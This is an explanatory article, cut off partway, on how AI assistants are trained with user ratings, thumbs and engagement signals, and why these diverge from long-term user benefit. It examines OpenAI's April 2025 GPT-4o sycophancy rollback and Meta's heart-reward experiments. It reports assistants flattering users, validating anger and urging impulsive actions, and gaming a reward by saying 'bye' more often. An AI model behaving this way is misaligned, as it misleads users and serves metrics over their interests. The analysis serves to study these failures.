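# Training AI assistants on long-term user outcomes instead of engagement or satisfaction

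## How assistants are trained and what user feedback measures

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word by training on huge amounts of text. Developers then train them further to answer people in conversation. Much of this further training rewards replies that people like when they read them. Developers collect ratings, side-by-side comparisons, thumbs-up clicks and usage figures, and adjust the model to score higher on these measures. A smaller and newer body of work tries to reward replies based on how well the user does afterwards.

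Satisfying a user now can conflict with helping them in the long term. Suppose a user shares a cover letter the night before the deadline and asks for an opinion. The assistant could call the letter warm and convincing and correct two commas, or it could point out that the letter barely mentions the job and suggest rewriting the middle. The praise is more pleasant to read, and a user who rates the reply immediately may well rate it higher. The employer answers three weeks later, when nobody is collecting ratings, so the feedback doesn't measure whether the letter worked.

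For many requests, a user's rating closely reflects whether the answer helped. A user who asks for a spreadsheet formula, for example, finds out within a minute whether it works. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that training on preferences works well when people can judge success immediately. They argue that it works badly for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the answer someone wants to hear often differs from the one that would help them.

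### The training sequence

The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. The RLHF Book, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, sets it out in three stages. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect requests paired with good replies and train the model to reproduce the replies word by word. Training scores the model only on the replies, not on the user's words, so it learns to answer questions rather than ask them. OpenAI's recipe used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million, mostly written by models.

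Training examples written by models are called synthetic data. A developer gives a strong model some seed requests and has it write more requests, along with the replies. To generate a whole conversation, a second model, the user simulator, plays the user. Training on repetitive, unfiltered output from a single model can narrow what the next model can produce, so filtering matters. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the web edition of the same book, recommends removing duplicates, using several source models, mixing in human text and applying strong quality filters. In rejection sampling, a common filter, the model writes several replies to the same request, a scoring model grades them, and developers keep the best one if it clears a threshold. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model instead criticises its own draft against a list of written principles and rewrites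 it, and the developers train on the final version.

User preferences can influence the assistant before any reinforcement learning. If the scoring model has learned what users enjoy, filtering keeps the examples they would enjoy, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the assistant to imitate them.

The second stage produces a reward model. Raters see a request x and two replies, and pick one. Developers then take a language model, usually the one they have just fine-tuned, and give it an output that is a single number, r(x, y), for a reply y. The usual training rule comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring the chosen reply y⁺ to the rejected reply y⁻ depends only on the difference between their scores:

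P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss is 0.69 when the two replies have equal scores. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen reply leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so the reward model learns which of two replies raters preferred, not whether either was good. Lambert notes that the preferred reply may be incorrect, since raters only compare it with the other reply shown.

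Reinforcement learning (RL) is the third stage. The assistant writes replies to fresh requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Without a restraint this process soon finds replies that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π is the assistant in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from the end of SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they assign to possible replies. Increasing β keeps the assistant closer to the frozen copy and limits how much it can change to increase its reward.

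Four algorithms recur in this literature. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes replies more likely when they score better than expected and limits how much a single update can change the model. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several replies to one request and compares each with the rest of the group. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward model, making the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) trains on single replies marked good or bad, as with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The four differ in compute and stability, but they all optimise for the feedback without measuring whether the person who gave it was better off.

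### What each signal records

The horizon of a reward is the period it covers, which can end with a single reply, end with the conversation, or extend weeks beyond it. Developers have signals with different horizons, and each is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want.

The most immediate feedback is a rating of a single reply. Paid raters usually compare two replies on a five- or eight-step scale, which developers then reduce to a win or a loss. Lambert estimates that a human judgement in 2026 costs from about $1 to more than $10, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. A small contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000. Raters also have unintended biases. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting, good openings and sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery that the evidence does not support.

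A single rater's comparison of two replies is a noisy measure even of preference, and the rater, unlike the user, doesn't have to use the reply. In *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of how Meta trained its chat characters, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies, then trained a reward model on the pairs where all three agreed. On new pairs, the model matched a single annotator's verdict 59.0% of the time, the same rate as a model without that training. On new pairs with unanimous verdicts, it matched 70.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the model without that training. The training had improved the model's predictions, but single verdicts were too noisy to show the improvement.

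A thumbs-up or a heart under a reply is easy for developers to collect and comes from people using the assistant for real problems. But only some users click, and the click doesn't show why they liked the reply. A user whose work is praised might click because the praise was accurate or because it was kind. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for the reasons in what users wrote next, since asking them directly can be disruptive. They searched two large collections of chat logs for implicit feedback, such as requests for clarification, and trained models on its content as well as on whether it was positive or negative. This improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

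Whether the user continues the conversation is a signal that can be recorded every time, without the user clicking anything. Nie and colleagues count a user as continuing if they send another message within ten minutes. The signal is ambiguous because people stop or continue for different reasons. An applicant whose letter is finished closes the window, while another who got a muddled answer writes back to ask what it meant, so the muddled answer scores higher.

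Whether users return the next day, or on more days of the week, takes longer to observe. Developers usually measure it with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions of the product. Meta's team typically put 10% of traffic in each group and waited a week. Because the test compares whole versions of the model, it can't show which reply brought a user back. It also can't show whether users returned because they benefited or out of habit. Anderson and colleagues observe that retention targets reward continued interaction even when the user would be better off with less.

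Some evidence suggests that users' satisfaction is only weakly related to whether they return. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of developers' prompts to an AI tool, compared the average sentiment of each developer's prompts over four weeks with whether that developer came back in the following four. The correlation was statistically significant but small, at 0.15, so sentiment accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in who returned. People keep using a tool because their employer pays for it, or drop one they liked because the project ended.

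A developer can collect feedback outside the product with a follow-up survey. Two weeks after a conversation, for example, it can ask whether the advice helped and whether the user regrets acting on it. The developer needs contact details and consent, and both sides need some patience. Many people will not answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. Users who followed bad advice may also defend it. Someone who sent a job application letter that the assistant overpraised, and heard nothing back, can blame the employer and still think well of the assistant.

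The measure furthest from the conversation is the outcome itself, such as how an interview goes or how a student does in an exam taken without the assistant. Anderson and colleagues use "long-horizon outcomes" for effects that can appear days, weeks or longer after the conversation, such as less regret, steady progress towards a goal, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. Psychologists have tested questionnaires for several of these, so they are not too vague to measure. They are still difficult to measure, because platforms rarely see what a user did next, and working out whether the assistant made the difference requires a comparison group. The effects can also take a long time to appear. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise.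 A team that stopped measuring after the first month would probably have reported a success. Even a good outcome measure covers only what someone chose to measure. A higher exam mark, for example, would not show that the student had stopped talking to classmates.

### The target and its stand-in

The mismatch has a simple formal statement. Write s₁, s₂, …, s_T for the user's circumstances in the days or weeks after a reply: whether the letter went out, whether an interview followed, whether the user can now write the next letter alone. The designer cares about some utility U over those later states, and would like the assistant to pick the reply y that maximises

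E[ U(s₁, …, s_T) | x, y ]

The training run instead maximises r(x, y), a number available now.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner takes a series of actions, each of which can change the world, and tries to maximize the sum of rewards over the whole episode, Σ γᵗ rₜ. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The RLHF Book explains that the standard method for language models treats one request and one reply as a complete episode, and the reply has no influence on the next request. Developers usually set γ to 1, which would give later rewards full weight in a longer episode but has no effect when the episode has only one step. The objective therefore leaves out the user's later states, and changing the algorithm's settings can't add them.

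Optimising for r is harmless wherever r ranks replies in the same order as U. Denton and colleagues describe current practice as assuming that momentary preference is a reliable guide to later benefit, and they call the resulting narrowness "alignment myopia". Where the two orders differ, optimisation does more harm than a casual look at the data would suggest, because it favours replies with unusually high r whatever the reason, and flattery is an easy way to raise r. The best-known case is the overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

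The reward r can differ from U because of two separate errors. The reward model may mispredict what raters would choose, an error that more or cleaner labels reduce. Raters may also choose responses that don't help them, and more labels would only train the model to predict those choices more accurately. The KL penalty limits the damage from both errors by limiting how far training moves the assistant from its starting model, but it doesn't correct the direction of that movement.

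### Credit assignment and shaping

Even if a developer measures the outcome, it is hard to work out which of the assistant's replies caused it. This is the problem of credit assignment. Suppose a job applicant gets an interview after the assistant has written them forty replies over three weeks. The applicant also talked to a friend and picked a firm that was short of staff. The developer could reward all forty replies and average over many applicants, since a useless remark should turn up in failures about as often as in successes, but averaging out the luck takes a very large number of applicants. Anderson and colleagues add that as outcomes take longer to appear and feedback becomes sparser, training tends to return to frequent, readily available signals, namely ratings and engagement.

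One long-standing remedy is shaping, in which the designer gives small extra rewards for signs of progress. Careless shaping fails in well-known ways. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a learner that must ride a bicycle to a goal and earns a bonus for staying upright. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles and collect the bonus forever. A soccer robot given a bonus for getting the ball can learn to keep touching the ball instead of scoring.

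Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a guess at how promising each state is, and pays the change in it for every move from a state s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An invented example shows why this is safe. Take γ = 1 and let Φ be the estimated chance of an interview. It starts at 0.2, rises to 0.5 after a good rewrite, falls to 0.4 after a poor suggestion, and counts as zero once the episode is over. The extra rewards are +0.3, −0.1 and −0.4, which add up to −0.2, or minus the starting potential. Any other path from the same start would give the same total, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. The assistant gets immediate credit for the good rewrite, but the extra rewards don't change how strategies rank by total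 reward. For other values of γ, the discounted bonuses cancel in the same way. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which applies the theorem to multi-turn conversations, sets two strict conditions: the bonus must use the same discount as the return, and the potential must be zero at the end. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best.

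Potential-based shaping can speed up learning where rewards are sparse, by 5 to 50 times according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), although a poor potential can slow it down. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for a common family of algorithms, shaping has the same effect as giving the learner the potential Φ as its initial estimate of each state's value, which experience then corrects.

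Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it cannot repair a wrong target. If the real reward is a thumbs-up at the end of the conversation and the potential Φ is a careful estimate of the user's well-being, the best policy is still the one that collects the most thumbs-ups, and the assistant may simply find it sooner. In standard training, with one reply per episode, the bonus is constant for each request and so doesn't affect which reply scores highest. Other bonuses do change the target, though not always as intended. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that giving a bonus at every step can favour longer episodes. A small reward for each message in which the user seems pleased would likewise reward an assistant for long conversations.

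### Mixing a rating with an outcome

Changing what the assistant aims at means changing the reward itself. A developer can lengthen the horizon, for instance by rewarding a reply for how the whole conversation ends, or can add the later outcome to the rating with some weight. The arithmetic of the weights is worth doing once, with invented numbers on a common scale from 0 to 1. The flattering reply to the cover letter earns a rating of 0.9 and a later outcome of 0.2. The candid reply earns 0.6 and 0.7. The developer trains on

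reward = w × rating + (1 − w) × outcome

The flattering reply then scores 0.2 + 0.7w and the candid one 0.7 − 0.1w. They tie at about 0.64 when w = 0.625, and the flattering reply scores higher when w is larger. If a developer splits the weight evenly, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.65 to 0.55. If the developer gives the outcome only 30% of the weight, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.69 to 0.63.

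The threshold equals the outcome gap between the replies divided by the sum of the two gaps, here 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625. Because the gaps differ from request to request, no single weight is right for all of them. A weight also means little until the developer has put both quantities on comparable scales, since Bradley–Terry scores are not limited to a range from 0 to 1.

The drift penalty's weight, β, determines how strongly training favors the reply with the higher reward. If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply and never gives any other, the optimal odds in favor of the higher-reward reply are e^(reward gap/β) to 1. With β = 0.1, training on ratings alone makes the flattering reply about 20 times as likely as the candid one. The even split makes the candid reply only 2.7 times as likely as the flattering one, so more than a quarter of users would still get the flattering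 reply.

Uncertainty about outcomes also favours the flattering reply. Developers seldom know the real outcome of each reply, so they must predict it, and cautious predictions lie closer to the average. Suppose the predicted outcomes are 0.4 for the flattering reply and 0.5 for the candid one. The ranking is still correct, but the outcome gap has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1. The threshold therefore drops to 0.25, meaning the candid reply scores higher only if the outcome carries more than three quarters of the weight.

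## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days after finishing the release. OpenAI explained the failure in two posts, and later press investigations described how staff came to choose that version.

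### Release and rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

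Users had complained right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes one who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it had potential. The New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI also reported faults more serious than flattery. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

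According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to a version from late March, which staff called GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't establish how much harm the April update did. The withdrawn version was in general use for only a few days, while the conversations in the article run from March through the summer, so the update can't account for all of them. There is also no comparison group, so it's unclear how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

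### The stated causes

OpenAI follows the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then reinforcement learning (RL), but it combines several rewards. These reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The company says that the choice of rewards and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

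The April update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, changes to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and fresher data. OpenAI says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that each change had looked beneficial on its own. It is less certain about what caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" is that the changes may have caused it in combination. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but says it has no evidence of a broad effect.

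The post doesn't give any weights or compare models trained with and without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't work out how much each change contributed. Other accounts are more definite. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams reviewed the components of the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. A later forum post, *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, directly attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy to the thumbs data. That may be right, but OpenAI's published explanation doesn't go that far.

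It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the post, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the clicks this way for the first time after collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs feedback as one of the signals the company uses to teach its models in general. Most likely, clicks already influenced training in some form, and the April update added a separate reward signal based on them.

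Adding a new reward can weaken the influence of an old one even if the old one stays the same, as in the cover-letter example, where a heavily weighted rating put the flattering reply ahead of the candid one. OpenAI also often tests adjustments separately before combining them into one model, so those tests may not show the combined effect.

Some invented numbers show how separate tests can mislead. Suppose the candid reply starts with a lead of 0.25 in total reward, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.1. Take the drift penalty from the previous section, with β = 0.1 and a starting model that is equally likely to give either reply:

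| Changes included | Lead of the candid reply | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 8% |
| Any one | 0.15 | 18% |
| All three | −0.05 | 62% |

Testing one change at a time shows a modest rise in flattery, which is easy to miss if no test measures it, but the combined model flatters most of the time. The sum is a simplification because memory and fresher data don't affect the reward this directly. It still fits OpenAI's account, in which each change looked good on its own but the combination failed.

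The thumbs reward was reasonable to try. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is useful for finding bad answers. It is less useful for choosing between two competent replies, because users may just click on the more agreeable one. Meta, whose chat characters the next section covers, reported a similar problem with thumbs data.

### How the update passed its tests

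OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before a release. Offline evaluations tested the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused mostly on malicious users, with some tests of high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the model in an A/B test.

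The offline results looked good because none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI says that some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off and some were worried about its tone and style, but that sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing. The Times's sources say that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the new version too eager to continue conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If these accounts are right, OpenAI had a fairly specific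 warning before the launch, and "slightly off" understates it.

OpenAI gave the A/B results more weight than that warning. Engineers had built many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back a model with good test results because of subjective impressions alone, and that it launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. Willison thinks the biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had talked to the model.

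The A/B test was also a poor check on this change. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and it had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-ups. A model that had learned to get them through flattery would also get them in the test, so distinguishing flattery from real improvement required a different measure.

Test users liked a version that the public then mocked, possibly because users rate one reply at a time, and a single warm reply is pleasant. The flattery becomes obvious only when the model praises one idea after another, or when people compare screenshots and see that it praises everyone. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in its first post, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

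### Choosing between models is also optimisation

Removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from training would not have removed the pressure to please users, because OpenAI also used users' reactions to decide which model to release. Suppose a developer trains several versions without any engagement signal, compares them in an A/B test and keeps the one that brings the most people back. Over many updates, this selection can make the product better at retaining people, through whatever differences between versions affect retention, even if training never rewards it.

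A simple model gives the size of the effect. Suppose n versions differ at random in how well they retain users and in how much they flatter, with a correlation ρ between the two, and that both follow a bell curve. If the developer picks the version with the highest retention, the expected increase in flattery, in standard deviations, is

ρ × m(n)

where m(n) is the average lead of the best of n random draws over the mean: 0.56 for two versions, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With five versions and a correlation of 0.5, each round adds 0.58 standard deviations of flattery. Five such rounds, each starting from the last winner with the same spread, add 2.9. The correlation is invented, and noise in real A/B tests would reduce the effect. For comparison, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year.

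Selection is much weaker than training, which limits the argument. Choosing one of five versions conveys at most 2.3 bits of information, while RL scores an enormous number of individual replies. An A/B test also can't create a behaviour that none of the versions has. A/B tests alone probably wouldn't have produced anything like HH. In April 2025, training on thumbs data made flattery more likely, and the A/B test favoured a version that had it.

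Retention partly reflects usefulness, since people abandon assistants that don't help them. If the versions in an A/B test differed greatly in usefulness, the test would often pick the most useful one. But OpenAI had already filtered its candidates for intelligence and safety, so the remaining versions probably differed less in those respects. When versions are similarly competent, differences in retention are more likely to come from tone.

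Developers also learn which training methods succeed and reuse them. A Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes this at OpenAI before the April update. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. Staff called training on these choices LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on LUPO showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people choose between answers from two models.

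That success led engineers to keep using user signals in later updates, even though some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. According to the Journal, the approach also raised the number of daily users considerably. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump", though the article gives no figure. OpenAI showed GPT-4o's contribution to daily use on internal dashboards and praised it at staff meetings, so the people choosing the next training method knew that training on user signals had brought users back.

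A developer can use A/B tests to reduce flattery by counting the sycophantic replies from each version and rejecting any version that exceeds a limit, however popular it is. To do this, the developer has to define sycophancy and be willing to give up growth.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first post promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would cover a longer period, but satisfaction is still the user's own judgment. In the second post, which focused on the release process, OpenAI committed to letting problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results are good, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and adding sycophancy evaluations. It also planned an optional early test phase for interested users and better A/B experiments. OpenAI did not explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

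The clearest published change to training came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report on the model, describes scoring replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, and using the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common with the fast version than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

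These are large reductions, and the tests on real traffic suggest that they extended beyond the prepared examples. Part of the improvement may come from learning what the grader dislikes if the same grader provided both the training reward and the test scores, which the card leaves unclear. The score also penalises a known fault in a single reply and doesn't measure whether anyone was better off later. OpenAI still trained the router, which decides which version of GPT-5 answers a request, partly on how often users preferred the responses.

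Many users complained that GPT-5, which was less agreeable than GPT-4o, was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users were still using it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Later satisfaction is an awkward training target because people who had used GPT-4o for months, and could compare it with a model that flattered them less, still wanted it back.

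In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5, OpenAI said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But OpenAI said that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. The return rate alone can't show whether people come back because they benefit or out of habit.

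Commercial pressure made the return rate more important that autumn. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, according to the Journal article that Low reposted, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave topping LM Arena as an example. OpenAI said that it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances feedback with expert review and safety testing. OpenAI may well have used these signals with better safeguards than in April, but it has not published the weights that would let outsiders check.

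OpenAI's public commitments have become firmer since then. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising replies for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The second wording is narrower, since it lets OpenAI decide which time on the site is beneficial. Neither commitment rules out choosing between models by how many people come back.

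In August 2025 OpenAI also said it was improving how it measures "real-world usefulness over the long term". As far as is publicly known, it has not published a method for measuring this or for rewarding it in training. The evaluations it has described check conversations for faults. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards for responding to people in distress. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI took real conversations without identifying details, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. The users never saw the new replies, so this method can't show what they would have done with them.

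OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) comes closer to addressing a long-term concern. It sets the rule that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age, and reports improved scores on emotional reliance in difficult test conversations for under-18s. These scores measure the model's replies, not users' dependence, which develops over weeks of use.

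OpenAI has also used feedback to find failures, without turning approval into a reward. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes having reasoning models read users' responses to ChatGPT to find failures that nobody had thought to test for. Developers can then investigate what prompted a user's annoyed correction, for example. The method depends on users reacting to the failure, which flattered users may not do until much later, if at all.

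## Meta's chat models: training on reactions and engagement

OpenAI has not published how much weight it gave to users' clicks. Meta has released more about similar training. Its paper on its general assistant gives the weight of each reward, and its paper on its chat characters gives A/B results for every version after the public launch.

Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to AI friends, mentors and fictional characters, had tried a simpler method in 2023. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small open model, GPT-J, on novels, because ordinary dialogue led to bland replies. They then trained a reward model on users' behavior. One label marked a reply as good if the user kept writing, and another if the user didn't regenerate it. They also tried star ratings, but 84% of rated replies got the maximum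 four stars. For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. They didn't train the chatbot any further.

Conversations became up to 70% longer. A 30-day test on new users compared three of the labels with the same chatbot without a reward model:

| A reply counts as good if the user | Conversation length | Users retained at day 30 |
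|---|---|---|
| keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| doesn't regenerate it | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continued conversation produced the longest chats but the smallest gain in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference is probably real. Conversation length was therefore a poor predictor of whether people came back, although companies use both to measure engagement. Chai wanted to increase retention, and the researchers did not study whether the people who stayed were better off.

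### Training on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argued that paid annotators who follow guidelines don't share the priorities of ordinary users. For Meta AI, the company's general assistant, they wanted a reaction that could represent users directly, and chose "love", a heart that users can add to a reply by holding a finger on it. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, but Meta has enough traffic to train on them, and a heart is easy to interpret. Users who leave hearts are also more likely to return. In a regression that controlled for first-day use, hearts had the strongest link with being active in days 8 to 14, thumbs-up had a weaker link, and thumbs-down had a negative one.

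Hearts can predict retention without causing it, because someone who already enjoys the assistant will both leave hearts and come back. Training a model to earn more hearts might therefore increase hearts without increasing retention.

The team's reward model, P[Love], estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart. The researchers trained a small Llama 3 model on a million examples, oversampling hearts to make up 10% of the data. Given one reply with a heart and one without, P[Love] scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, P[Love]'s average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests. But it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores because users rarely react well to refusals.

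The researchers then trained three copies of a larger Llama 3 model. All three were rewarded for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and for safety, with a weight of 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 for one copy, 0.1 for another and 0.3 for the third. Each reward had its own set of requests. The model wrote four replies to each request, and training reinforced the best one, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the A/B test, each copy answered at least a million user messages.

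| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts remained rare even at the highest weight, which added 28 per 100,000 replies. The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while its replies stayed about the same length. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

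Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because only the gap between two replies' reward-model scores affects which one wins. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.07 means annotators would prefer the original model's reply about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. The paper's introduction claims that training maintained helpfulness and safety. For helpfulness, that claim is fair at the lower weight but less so at the higher one. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point at both weights.

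The clearest reward hacking was that the trained assistant said goodbye more often. People often leave a heart as they sign off, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one. The version that weighted hearts most heavily repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The paper lists the version with a moderate weight as free of visible reward hacking, but that version said "bye" nearly three times as often as the original. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

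The increase in goodbyes explains little of the 28% gain in hearts. If a message with "bye" is twice as likely as average to earn a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. Excess warmth is harder to detect than misplaced goodbyes, which are easy to spot and count, because a reply that is slightly too warm for the situation looks like good service.

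The team limited the problem by lowering the weight on hearts, and suggested that future work reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. The researchers chose hearts because of their link with retention, but they report no retention figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell whether the more cheerful assistant brought more people back.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

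Nie and colleagues, whose experiment with three annotators appeared in the first section, aimed directly to increase use of their model, CharacterFlywheel. It plays characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024.

The team couldn't train on engagement directly because no formula connects a small change in a model's parameters to the number of days people open an app. It compares its method to climbing a hill of unknown shape. In each cycle, the team gathers conversations near the current model's behaviour, estimates which replies are more engaging, moves the model slightly towards those replies and tests the result on users.

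Each cycle starts with data from real conversations and internal testers. The team filters out private and unsafe material, removes near-duplicates and adjusts the mix so that, for example, at least 10% of the samples are opening exchanges and no character supplies more than 3%. Annotators then rank the replies in each pair by how engaging they are, flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.

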